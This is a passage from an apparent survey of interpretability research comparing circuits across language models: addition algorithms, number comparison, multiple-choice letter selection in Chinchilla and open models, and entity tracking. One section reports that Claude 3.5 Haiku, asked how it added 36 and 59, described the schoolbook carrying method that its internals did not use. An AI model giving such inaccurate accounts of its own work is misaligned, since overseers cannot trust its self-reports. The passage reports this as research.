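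Schiffman therefore extracted cores at two places, the second mention of the repeated name and the final token. Together the two cores had 16 to 143 dimensions, or 1.6 to 4.8% of the model's width. On new sentences with new names, keeping only these cores preserved the behavior almost perfectly, and flipping either one reversed the answer. Removing both lowered the score to between 0.53 and 0.69, where 0.5 is chance, so a little information survived in some models.

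The two cores are linked by a linear rule, or operator. If z_S is the state of the core at the repeated name and z_E the state at the final token, with bars for averages, then

z_E ≈ z̄_E + A(z_S − z̄_S)

The matrix A describes how a change at the repeated name affects the final token. Schiffman fitted it on ordinary runs of each model. When Schiffman replaced the core at the repeated name with the one from the paired sentence, A predicted 61 to 87% of the resulting change at the final token.

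Schiffman also carried A from one model to another. Because each model has its own coordinates, this takes two translations, one for each core:

A_target ≈ M_E A_source M_S

Here M_S converts the target model's state at the repeated name into the source model's coordinates, and M_E converts the result back at the final token. Schiffman fitted the translations on half of 652 sentence pairs and tested on the other half. The borrowed operator explained 60% of the target's response on average across all 30 pairings of source and target, compared with 77% for the target's own operator. With scrambled translations, it explained close to none. Borrowed operators worked best in GPT-2 small, where they explained 89% of the response, and explained about half in GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 large and Qwen2.5.

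This is the strongest evidence here that the relation between two stages of a computation carries over between model families. However, the translations require recordings from inside both models, so an operator from GPT-2 small cannot predict anything about Qwen2.5 without recordings from Qwen2.5. Extracting a core also requires gradients, so, as Schiffman notes, outsiders cannot apply the method to a model they can only query.

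### Where heads and edges diverge

Finer-grained comparisons give a less uniform picture. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied edges, the connections through which one component reads what another has written. Their main task was copying. After a passage such as "A B C D … A B C", the model should produce D. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and varied only how common the words were. (Pythia-160M, which failed Venkatesh's induction test, scored at least 92.9% here, perhaps because the prompt repeated five tokens before asking for the next instead of one.)

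An automated procedure started from the whole network and removed an edge whenever doing so changed the output by less than a set threshold. The team ran it three times for each of five word-frequency conditions, producing 15 circuits per model. They kept only the edges that appeared in all five conditions and measured how much of the full circuit's accuracy those edges recovered.

| Model | Accuracy recovered by edges found in all five conditions |
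|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 71.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 66.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 53.3% |
| Pythia-1B | 44.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 13.7% |

These edges are shared between conditions within one model, not between models. The team's other tests suggest that larger models use similar mechanisms for common and rare words, although the decline alone would suggest otherwise. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. Edges that appeared in only one condition helped nearly as much on the other conditions as on their own. When the team replaced a model's internal activity on one kind of word with its activity on another, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time in those larger models.

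Much of the variation came from the search itself. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27% of edges recurred in all three runs on the same kind of word, although the circuits performed equally well. Makou and colleagues argue that larger models have more interchangeable routes and that the search keeps one or another more or less by chance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy after one cue and to recall memorized pairs after another. The circuits for the two rules did not transfer to each other at all.

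A smaller study of verb agreement in the same models gave a similar result. Edges found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy, while the stricter set recovered much less.

The answer also depends on the unit researchers count. Accuracy in Pythia-1.4B rose by 85 percentage points when the team kept every outgoing connection of any component in the strict set instead of only the selected edges. Two models or conditions can therefore look alike when compared by heads and very different when compared by edges.

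Verb agreement in other languages also does not follow a simple rule about model size. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) patched attention heads in six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using prompts in 29 languages such as "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he". Within each model, they mapped how much each head contributed for each language and compared the maps. The maps for languages whose verbs change with the subject had an average correlation of 0.59 with one another. The maps for languages whose verbs do not, such as Chinese and Swedish, were much less similar to them. English was closer to the first group in the third person singular, where its verbs add an "s".

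Gidi and colleagues compared how strongly models of different sizes reused heads across languages. Reuse rose with size in some model families and stayed nearly flat in others. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made only small changes in no consistent direction. The team did not compare individual heads, because head numbers do not correspond from one model to another. The prompts were grammar exercises, and the team kept only cases that the models got right, so the maps may not describe agreement in ordinary sentences.

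### How models can share a subspace but not a circuit

The additive form of the residual stream accounts for most of the apparent conflict. Suppose q is the axis for grammatical number and c₁, c₂, … are the contributions of the components up to some layer. The model's position on the axis is

q · h = q · h₀ + q · c₁ + q · c₂ + …

Later layers respond to the total of earlier contributions. One head that adds 6 has the same effect as three heads that add 2 each, so many sets of heads and edges can produce a position of 6. When a name mover in Pythia-160M stops working and others take over, the individual contributions change, but their total can stay about the same. An edge-pruning procedure evaluates the contributions separately and may keep different ones on each run. Schiffman's interventions act on the total at one layer, regardless of which components produced it.

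Models also differ in their coordinates, which training fixes arbitrarily. The axis for grammatical number has 768 components in GPT-2 small and 5,120 in Qwen2.5, so the two axes cannot be identical, but they can still order the same sentences in the same way. The claim that holds across models is that a translation exists between their axes, which is closer to weak universality than to strong universality.

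How much a researcher can learn from this depends on how much the task requires of every model. Any network that chooses verbs correctly must end up with some signal for singular or plural, so a common signal is less surprising than a common method. Schiffman answers part of this objection. A single output measure does not by itself force a single axis, since the output can respond to different directions on different prompts, and the recipient task needed many dimensions even though its measure was also one number. The operator between two sites constrains the method further because it fixes how an earlier state relates to a later one, but it does not show which heads carry the information or whether they do it in one step or several.

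The same component may not perform the same computation either. Makou and colleagues cite a 2026 study of the recipient task in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model. In that study, Franco and colleagues found that a name-mover head could keep its role across differently worded prompts while the internal signals it relied on changed completely.

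## Addition and number comparison

Researchers have traced how single-layer transformers, open-weight models with billions of parameters, and one closed model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, perform addition. The single-layer transformers learned modular addition, a simpler task in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. This task has a known set of exact solutions.

### Adding by rotation

The rotation method described in the opening section comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which trained one-layer transformers to add numbers as on a clock with 113 hours. The training data contained 30% of the possible pairs. The networks first memorized those pairs and failed on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes through the data they began to get nearly all the unseen pairs right.

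On an ordinary 12-hour clock, the method computes 10 + 3 as follows.

1. It represents each number as a point on a circle. Each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1).
2. It combines the coordinates with the trigonometric rules for adding angles:

   cos(300° + 90°) = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

   sin(300° + 90°) = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

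The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30°, the position of 1. The model then scores every possible answer c by cos(390° − 30°c). The right answer, 1, scores 1. Its neighbors, 12 and 2, score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 hours, neighboring answers are much harder to tell apart. If each hour is one step around the circle (k = 1 in the earlier formula), the answer next to the right one scores 0.998. If each hour is 35 steps, the neighbor's score falls to −0.37, but an answer 42 hours off now scores 0.998. Only the right answer scores 1 at every step size, so a network can separate the candidates by adding their scores at several step sizes. The main network in the study used five step sizes, or frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Five cosines of this kind accounted for 95% of the variation in its output scores. When the team removed those five frequencies, performance fell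 to chance, and when they removed all the others, it improved slightly.

### Pizza slices and other solutions

Step 2 requires the network to multiply one number's coordinates by the other's, which attention makes possible. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add on a 59-hour clock and fixed the attention in some of them so that every token got the same weight. The networks with fixed attention also learned the task, but with a different algorithm.

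The pizza algorithm averages the two points and uses the position of their midpoint to find the answer. On the 12-hour clock, 12 + 1, 5 + 8 and 10 + 3 all equal 1. Their midpoints are at different distances from the center (0.97, 0.71 and 0.26 on a circle of radius 1), but all three are on the same line through it. Each answer has its own line, and the region around it forms two opposite slices of the pizza. Finding the slice takes only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can compute easily.

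The weak point is pairs of opposite numbers. The midpoints of 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are both at the exact center, although the answers are 8 and 10. Pairs that are nearly opposite give weak signals, so the score depends on the distance between the two numbers:

score(c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

The clock algorithm has only the second factor. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a fixed-attention network to one of its circles, the full formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. That circle alone got only 32.8% of sums right, but three circles together got 91.4%, because each compensates for inputs the others handle poorly.

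Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention set between the two extremes. As they increased the share of normal attention, the networks switched sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock. Wider networks needed a larger share to switch, so two networks that differ only in width can both score 100% with different algorithms. About 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, whose algorithms the team left for later work.

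*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* presents both the clock and the pizza as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine any whole number below 15. In one of the pizza networks Zhong's team trained, a neuron that was strongly active for some number was also strongly active for the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. A group of such neurons narrows the answer to roughly evenly spaced candidates, and groups with different spacings together narrow these to one. The same pattern appeared in a clock network.

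Combining two rearrangements of five objects into one, another of the tasks that Chughtai and colleagues studied, follows the same general recipe as clock addition. There are 120 rearrangements, and the network replaces each with a table of numbers, or matrix. Write ρ(a) for the matrix of rearrangement a. The network multiplies ρ(a) by ρ(b) to get the matrix of the combined rearrangement, then scores each candidate c by

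score(c) = trace(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹)

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when c is the right answer. For clock addition the matrices are rotations, and this reduces to the cosine formula.

Several families of matrices work for this task. The simplest has a single entry, +1 or −1, which shows whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, but this only halves the list of candidates. Across 50 seeds, networks most often combined this family with one of 4 × 4 matrices, but some learned three or more families, and the order of learning varied. Networks often learned 5 × 5 matrices, although the team had expected them to learn simpler families more often. They also learned one 4 × 4 family more often than another that would have performed better for the same total size of weights. Schiffman trained three networks from different seeds to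 add on a 53-hour clock, and all three learned to do it by rotation but with different step sizes.

### Two accounts of addition in the same open models

Ordinary addition does not wrap around, and language models learn it while learning to predict text. Two teams have examined how open-weight models add, and both included GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Pythia-6.9B.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) also studied Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters. They describe the 8-billion-parameter model in most detail. In that model, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the final token, and neurons in the middle and late layers then produced the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to do this. The team plotted each of these neurons' activity against both numbers in the problem. One neuron was active in subtractions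 whose result was between 150 and 180. Others responded when, for example, the first number was even. In 226 − 68, several such neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the highest-scoring answer. The team calls this a "bag of heuristics". An automated procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to simple rules like these.

To test the account, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that followed one rule. Accuracy on the problems it covered fell by 29 points on average, from 95%. Several rules support each answer, which explains why accuracy did not collapse. Switching off the neurons whose rules matched a particular problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, these rules already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic at training step 23,000 of 143,000, the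 earliest snapshot with good performance, so they did not replace an earlier method.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked instead at how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) represent numbers. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, of which the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. In the residual stream, a number a was close to a combination of nine quantities:

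helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Here C is a matrix that maps these quantities into the model's activity. As the number increases, the first quantity traces a straight line and the others trace circles, on which numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like a spring. To add 36 and 59, a model could add their angles on each circle. On the circle of 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These add up to 540°, which is the same angle as 180°, the position of 5. On the circle of 100, the angles add up to 342°, the position of 95.

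Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's activity for a number with the fitted helix and measured how much the correct answer's score rose. Copying the complete activity raised the score by 8.34, and the helix alone raised it by 7.21. The nine directions along which the activity varied most raised it by only 6.13, so the helix captured what the model uses for addition better than a general summary of the same size. The helix did worse than that summary on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. GPT-J has 28 layers and did the addition in three stages. Attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 moved the two numbers' helices to the final token, neurons in layers 14 to 18 built a helix for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turned that helix into an answer.

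In both accounts, a few heads move the numbers and later neurons do the arithmetic. Much of the remaining difference is in the level of description. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons rose and fell with the first number, the second number and their sum, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A neuron that reads the period-2 circle and is active only above a threshold will look like a rule for even numbers. One that reads the line or the period-100 circle can look like a rule for a range of results. The two papers may therefore describe the same neuron differently, one as a heuristic and the other as reading the helix.

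The two studies disagree about whether a single procedure connects the neurons. Nikankin and colleagues describe independent rules and consider periodic features only part of the picture. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step in which the neurons combine two helices into one. They suspect that this step uses the trigonometric rules above, and acknowledge that the clock may be one of several methods working together. The helix for the sum mattered less in Llama 3.1 than in the other two models, perhaps because Llama's neurons have a different design. The evidence is therefore stronger for a shared way of representing numbers than for a shared way of adding them.

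### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The company's researchers, who have access to this closed model's internals, traced how its features affect one another and found two parallel paths. One estimates roughly how large the answer is, and the other works out its last digit exactly, which here is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. If the estimate is somewhere in the 90s, only 95 fits both.

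When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing sums. Claude's explanation is therefore poor evidence about its method. This matters for capacity claims about closed models, because outsiders can ask for an explanation but cannot check it against the model's internals.

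| | Helix (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1) | Heuristics (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3) | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the answer | A line and a circle of 100 | Neurons for ranges of results | A path that makes a rough estimate |
| Last digit | Circles of 2, 5 and 10 | Neurons for patterns such as even numbers | A path that finds it exactly |
| How the parts combine | Neurons build a helix for the sum, and later ones read it | Many small increases in the right answer's score | The two paths interact to give the answer |

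In all three columns, coarse and fine information about the number exists side by side, and no step carries a 1 from one column of digits to the next. This pattern is the best candidate for something that holds across open and closed models, although part of the agreement comes from the task, since any correct answer must have the right size and last digit. Anthropic describes two separate paths for one sum, whereas the open-model studies analyzed the same mechanism over many problems and found either one combined representation or a large collection of rules. Anthropic's description does not establish that Claude places numbers on a helix. The company also says that its method captures only part of the model's computation and may introduce artifacts.

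Tokenization may explain some of the similarity between the open models. GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the Llama models all encode a number such as 36 as a single token. Gemma-2-9B uses a separate token for each digit, and Kantamneni and Tegmark expect it to need extra steps to combine them. Nikankin and colleagues also warn that their conclusions might not hold for models that split numbers this way.

All these analyses used numerals. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic problems written in numerals and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% for numerals, 36.4% for English words, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian, and every model did best on numerals, with English next. The researchers then compared each model's circuits for the different formats, taking the top 1% of units for each format as its circuit.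 In every model, the English circuit overlapped the numeral circuit more than the Spanish or Italian circuit did. Models with more overlap tended to be more accurate in English (correlation 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), but the link for Italian was not statistically significant. A circuit found using numeral problems such as "36 + 59" may therefore not be the one a model uses for addition in other formats.

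### Which number is larger

Models of about the same size can use different components to compare two numbers. *Beyond Patching* (2026) traced the comparison in GPT-2 small to two attention heads. In Pythia-160M, it found five heads and contributing neurons late in the network, some of which also helped with subject-verb agreement. Of the tasks tested, number comparison showed the largest difference between the two models.

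Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, asked whether larger models resemble one another more. They gave six open-weight models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?", which each model got right at least 98% of the time. They patched activations between each question and a version with the numbers swapped, and measured how far each attention head restored the original answer. They also looked for where in each network "yes" and "no" prompts separated along the two directions in which activity varied most.

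| Model | First layer whose input separates yes from no | Share of depth | Scores of the two strongest heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18 of 28 | 64% | 0.32, 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 25 of 36 | 69% | 0.37, 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23 of 36 | 64% | 0.33, 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19 of 28 | 68% | 0.22, 0.13 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 13 of 32 | 41% | 0.23, 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 18 of 42 (partly) | 43% | 0.08, 0.07 |

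A head's score is the share of the original answer's advantage that the head restores by itself.

In all four Qwen models, the signal appears about two-thirds of the way through the network, just after the layer that contains the strongest head. Adding that head's main direction to its output, or subtracting it, shifted the model's answer steadily and often reversed it. In the 3-billion-parameter model, one earlier head fed the two strongest, which fed neurons that favored "yes" and neurons that favored "no". Bhardia and colleagues report the same branching structure in all four models, but their measurements support it less strongly in the two larger ones. The strongest connection between heads, on the same scale as the head scores, was 0.40 in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.15 in the 3-billion-parameter model, but 0.06 and 0.02 in the two larger models.

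In Llama and Gemma, the signal was already present several layers before the strongest head, so that head probably passes on a comparison that other components made. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that these models spread the computation over many components. The head scores support this for Gemma, where no head stands out. They support it less well for Llama, whose strongest head leads the second by more than Qwen2.5-7B's does. The early appearance of the signal is better evidence that Llama differs from Qwen2.5-7B.

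The difference may not be due to model family alone, because the Llama and Gemma models were instruction-tuned, while the paper does not label the Qwen models as tuned. The search could also miss a signal that lies along a direction with little variation. Even so, the results fit Venkatesh's finding, described in the previous section, that a circuit's form depends more on model family than on size.

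Changing the activity at the start of each number did have a large effect on the answer in all six models. The task makes this likely, because two random four-digit numbers have different first digits about eight times in nine, and the first digit then decides the comparison. The result is also less alike across models than it looks, because Llama 3 can put up to three digits in one token, so the start of a number there probably included more than the first digit.

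Probes, which can detect signals that vary little, give further evidence. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), researchers trained probes to estimate the size of each of two numbers written in different notations, then compared the estimates. In every model, this comparison became unreliable when one number was less than twice the other, as with 500 and 600. Probes trained to read directly which number was larger generally did better, and did much better in four of the seven open models. The researchers infer that those four models compare the numbers internally and do not just store two rough sizes.

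## Answering multiple-choice questions in a closed 70-billion-parameter model

Apart from one trace of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the sentence and arithmetic circuits described so far come from models that anyone can download. In July 2023, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the same kinds of method to study how Chinchilla, one of the company's closed models, answers multiple-choice questions (*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*). Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small, where the recipient circuit was found. But this was an early test on a model from 2022, and outsiders can now download models just as large.

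### A skill that only the largest Chinchilla had

To answer a multiple-choice question with a letter, a model has to work out which option is right and then find that option's letter. The team studied only the second step. They compared three sizes of Chinchilla on MMLU, a benchmark of roughly 16,000 questions on subjects from high school biology to professional accounting, and gave each model five worked examples before each question.

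| Parameters | Accuracy, scored by letter | Accuracy, scored by the option's text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 25% expected from guessing when the team scored it on the text of the options, but not when it had to give a letter. The team also wrote questions that need no knowledge, such as which of four options matches the word fragment "concent". Only the largest model beat chance on these. The smaller ones spread their probability evenly over A, B, C and D, so they had learned to answer with a letter but not which letter to choose.

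The researchers suspect that the smaller models failed because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is hard for a network to learn. Whatever the reason, the researchers could not find the circuit in a small Chinchilla and then look for it in the large one. The study therefore tests whether methods carry over to a large model, not whether a particular circuit does.

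### From 5,200 components to 45

Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one block of neurons, for a total of 5,200 components. The team narrowed these down in three steps.

1. **Direct effect.** The team calculated what each component's output alone adds to the final scores. For a component with output f, the contribution is Δ = W f / s, where W converts activity into scores for the four letters and s is the overall size of the final residual stream. The team then subtracted the average over the four letters. A component that adds 3 to B and 1 to each of the others has an average of 1.5, so its net effect on B is +1.5. Over 128 questions, 45 components (32 heads and 13 blocks of neurons) supplied 80% of all the positive effect on the right letter.
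2. **Activation patching.** A direct effect leaves out whatever later components do in response. The team therefore patched in each component's output from a question with a different right answer and measured how far the answer moved. When they copied all 45 components at once, the model recovered most of its accuracy.
3. **Attention patterns.** For each of the 32 heads, the team looked at where it attends from the last token of the prompt.

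The results for single components were much less tidy than the result for the whole set. The two components with the largest direct effects had far smaller effects under patching. Nearly all of the 45 lowered the right letter's score on questions whose answer was B, and the team could not explain why. They suspect that later parts of the model sometimes compensate for a changed component, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small's recipient circuit.

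The heads fell into four rough groups:

- Correct letter heads attend to the label of the right option and raise that letter's score.
- Uniform heads spread their attention about equally over the four labels.
- Single letter heads attend mostly to one fixed letter, whatever the answer is.
- Amplification heads attend to the last few tokens, and probably strengthen a signal that is already there.

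The correct letter heads looked most like part of a general method, but they could not select the answer alone. A label comes before the text of its option, and a transformer passes information only forward through the text, so the "C" in a prompt cannot contain information about whether option C is right. Some other part of the model must determine which label the heads attend to.

The team traced this signal to a few earlier heads, which they named content gatherers. The most important, head 18 of layer 24, attends from the last token to the end of the right option's text and brings information back, which the correct letter heads then use to find the label. This head had little direct effect on the answer but a very large effect under patching, because it works through the other heads. The team calls this part of the analysis preliminary and did not establish how the content gatherers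 recognize the right option.

### What the correct letter heads represent

Earlier work had mostly mapped which components pass information to which others. Lieberum and colleagues also wanted to know what that information was, so they could predict how the heads would behave on unfamiliar prompts.

A head attends to a label when its query at the last token matches the label's key. For each correct letter head, the team collected queries and keys from 1,024 questions and split each into its average (q̄, k̄) and its deviation from the average (q̃, k̃):

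q · k = q̄ · k̄ + q̃ · k̄ + q̄ · k̃ + q̃ · k̃

The first two terms are the same for all four labels. The third would favor the correct label if correct labels shared a general signal of correctness, but the team found none. Only the last term distinguished the correct label, so the head must match information about the particular answer with information about the particular label.

The team then kept only the three directions along which these deviations varied most, and the heads worked as well as they did with all of them. In head 62 of layer 40, which had the largest direct effect of any component, the keys for the four labels formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries clustered, though less neatly, in the direction of the correct label's corner. Four points always fit into three dimensions once their average is subtracted, so the compression shows that the head needs little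 beyond the identities of the four labels, but not what property distinguishes them.

The researchers guessed that the property was position in a list, such as "third item". If so, the same three directions should still work after a change of labels. They tested several changes:

- Different punctuation between the options, or no introductory sentence, made no significant difference.
- With random capital letters such as O, E, B and P, the three directions recovered only a third to a half of the loss (prediction error).
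- With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task poorly even without any intervention. The correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing, and they paid almost no attention to the numbers.

With new labels, the queries and keys kept roughly their old directions but became shorter, which shrinks the differences between attention scores because each score is the product of a query and a key. Suppose the right label scores 4 points higher than each of the other three, which gives it 95% of the attention that the four share. If the query and key both shrink by half, the lead falls to 1 point and the share to 48%.

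The directions therefore seem to combine a general signal for list position with something specific to A, B, C and D. The team suggests that the model may have seen far more lists labeled A to D than lists with random letters. They also described the head as a short program that looks up each item's number, finds the one that matches the right answer and copies its label. They warn that "item number" is only a first approximation, and that the program leaves out details that probably matter for unusual lists, such as one labeled 1, 2, C, D.

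The techniques worked at this scale with little change, and mostly the same components turned up on the questions that need no knowledge. Venkatesh also reads the study as a success for the techniques and a partial success for understanding the components. The study is good evidence that circuit analysis can locate important components in a closed model with 70 billion parameters, but weak evidence that Chinchilla represents list positions in general. Lieberum and colleagues left open whether other models use a similar algorithm.

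### Smaller open models learn the same skill

Later work suggests that the skill depends more on training than on size. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested models on questions that contain their own answer, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Gemma-2 with 2 billion got all of them right, while GPT-2 small got 6%. (It could score below the 25% expected from guessing because it was free to write something other than a letter.) These are not the questions DeepMind used, but they also separate finding the letter from knowing the answer. By this measure, an open model with less than a hundredth of Chinchilla's parameters can stand in for it on this task.

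Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, used the training snapshots published by Olmo 7B's developers to find when the model learns the skill. Its accuracy on similar color questions rose from near chance to near 100% between training steps 80,000 and 100,000.

The team then examined the instruction-tuned version of Olmo 7B, along with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. In Olmo, patching the activity of layer 24 was enough to change the answer, and one attention head accounted for the effect. Later layers then raised the chosen letter's score through one to four of the 32 heads in each layer. The most important layers differed even between models of similar size.

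In Olmo, as in Chinchilla, a small number of attention heads contributed most to the answer, and some favored particular letters. Most of the 13 MLP blocks in Chinchilla favored one or two letters, whereas Olmo's neurons raised the scores of all four together and did not help to choose among them.

Olmo and Qwen2.5 also had trouble with unusual labels. When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, both models at first gave probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the right labels only in a late layer. Wiegreffe and colleagues do not report this for Llama. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) found a similar difference in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*. When they shuffled the labels, the internal representations of the options changed substantially in Qwen3-8B, while those in Llama-3.2-3B mostly followed the order of the list. Chinchilla's mixture of list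 position and letter identity may therefore be common, in proportions that vary by model family.

### Choosing an option before finding its letter

Wong and colleagues also found that the models choose an option before they choose its letter. They trained probes to predict the answer from the models' activity at different points in the prompt, then shuffled the labels without moving the options. Just after the last option, the probes could predict the chosen option's position in the list but not its letter. Near the end of the prompt, they could predict the letter but no longer the position.

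Altering the signal that the probe read just after the last option barely changed the answer. The models also carry a signal, at the line break after each option, for whether that option is right. Changing this one direction had more effect, restoring 75 to 87% of the original answer's score in Llama and 38 to 45% in Qwen.

Attention heads that use these line breaks are the part of Chinchilla's circuit with the best evidence in other models. Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, examined 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the middle layers of every model, they found heads that match the last token of the prompt to the line break after the right option. They call these select-and-copy heads and score each option i by

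S(i) = q · kᵢ

where q is the head's query at the last token and kᵢ is its key at the line break after option i. When they disabled all such heads in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy dropped to near chance. The best heads worked across datasets and did not depend on which symbols labeled the options.

That last result need not conflict with Chinchilla's poor performance on new labels, because the two findings concern different steps. Select-and-copy heads pick out an option by its content, as content gatherers do. Chinchilla had trouble at a later step, when its correct letter heads had to find the label.

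A single head can also be more accurate than the whole model. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short text, Llama 3.1 70B got 69.5% right, while the option its best head scored highest was right 85.2% of the time. Tulchinskii and colleagues chose that head using about 500 questions with known answers, which the model did not have, and the same method gave no gain in Llama 3 70B. Still, a model's letter answers can understate what it has computed, which matters when claims about a closed model's capabilities rest on multiple-choice scores.

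Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, studied how misleading text changes a model's answer and traced the effect to one or two attention heads in each of four open models. They compared these heads with the published description of Chinchilla and concluded that the heads are closer to content gatherers than to correct letter heads because, like content gatherers, they attend to the end of an option. Their analysis also fills a gap in the DeepMind study by showing how the heads choose between options. The heads rely largely on a single direction in the activity at the end of each option, and the option that scores highest along it gets the most attention.

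To check that the heads also matter when no persuasion is involved, Sun and colleagues used pairs of questions. One version gives too little information, so the right choice is "cannot be determined", and the other adds the missing fact. They copied the output of one head from the run with the missing fact into the run without it, and counted how often the model switched to the answer that is correct given that fact.

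| Model | Head | Rank among all heads | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | Layer 17, head 24 | 1 | 44.6% |
| Gemma-3 12B | Layer 29, head 11 | 1 | 47.4% |
| OLMo-2 7B | Layer 18, head 19 | 2 | 40.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | Layer 24, head 29 | 1 | 6.0% |

In Qwen3, the head moved the scores far toward the right answer, but usually not far enough to overcome the model's bias toward "cannot be determined."

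These heads function like Chinchilla's content gatherers but appear later, between half and two-thirds of the way through their networks, while Chinchilla's main content gatherer is less than a third of the way through.

The evidence that correct letter heads recur is weaker. Tulchinskii and colleagues found that heads in some of their models could use the label instead of the line break, but not consistently. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), a study of questions about images, identified heads that attend strongly to the labels and copy them. Accuracy was higher with sets of labels that drew more decisive attention from these heads, both on the dataset used to find the heads and on a second one. This fits what Lieberum and colleagues saw when they changed Chinchilla's labels, but it is a correlation and does not show that the heads represent an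 item's place in the list.

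## Tracking objects and beliefs, before and after fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's parameters, so differences between the two come from the extra training. Comparing them therefore isolates the effect of the training regime better than comparing models from different families. Researchers have used such pairs to study entity tracking, the ability to keep track of which things go together. After reading "The apple is in Box F", a model with this ability can complete "Box F contains the". Entity tracking also plays a part in working out what another person believes when that belief may be wrong, a task that psychologists set for children.

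### The same circuit in four Llama models

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on conversations shared by chatbot users. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were fine-tuned on arithmetic, which adjusted a small set of added parameters in Goat and all the parameters in FLoat. Each prompt placed seven objects in seven boxes and asked for the contents of one, so guessing randomly among the seven objects would be right about 14% of the time.

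The team first located the circuit in the base model. They replaced the activity on one path between components with activity from a scrambled prompt, and kept the paths where this most reduced the probability of the right answer. After they discarded heads that contributed little, 72 heads remained, in four groups:

1. Structure readers, at the first "F", attend to the other tokens in its clause.
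2. Position detectors, at the second "F", pick up where that clause comes in the list.
3. Position transmitters carry this position to the final token.
4. Value fetchers use the position to attend to "apple" and copy it to the output.

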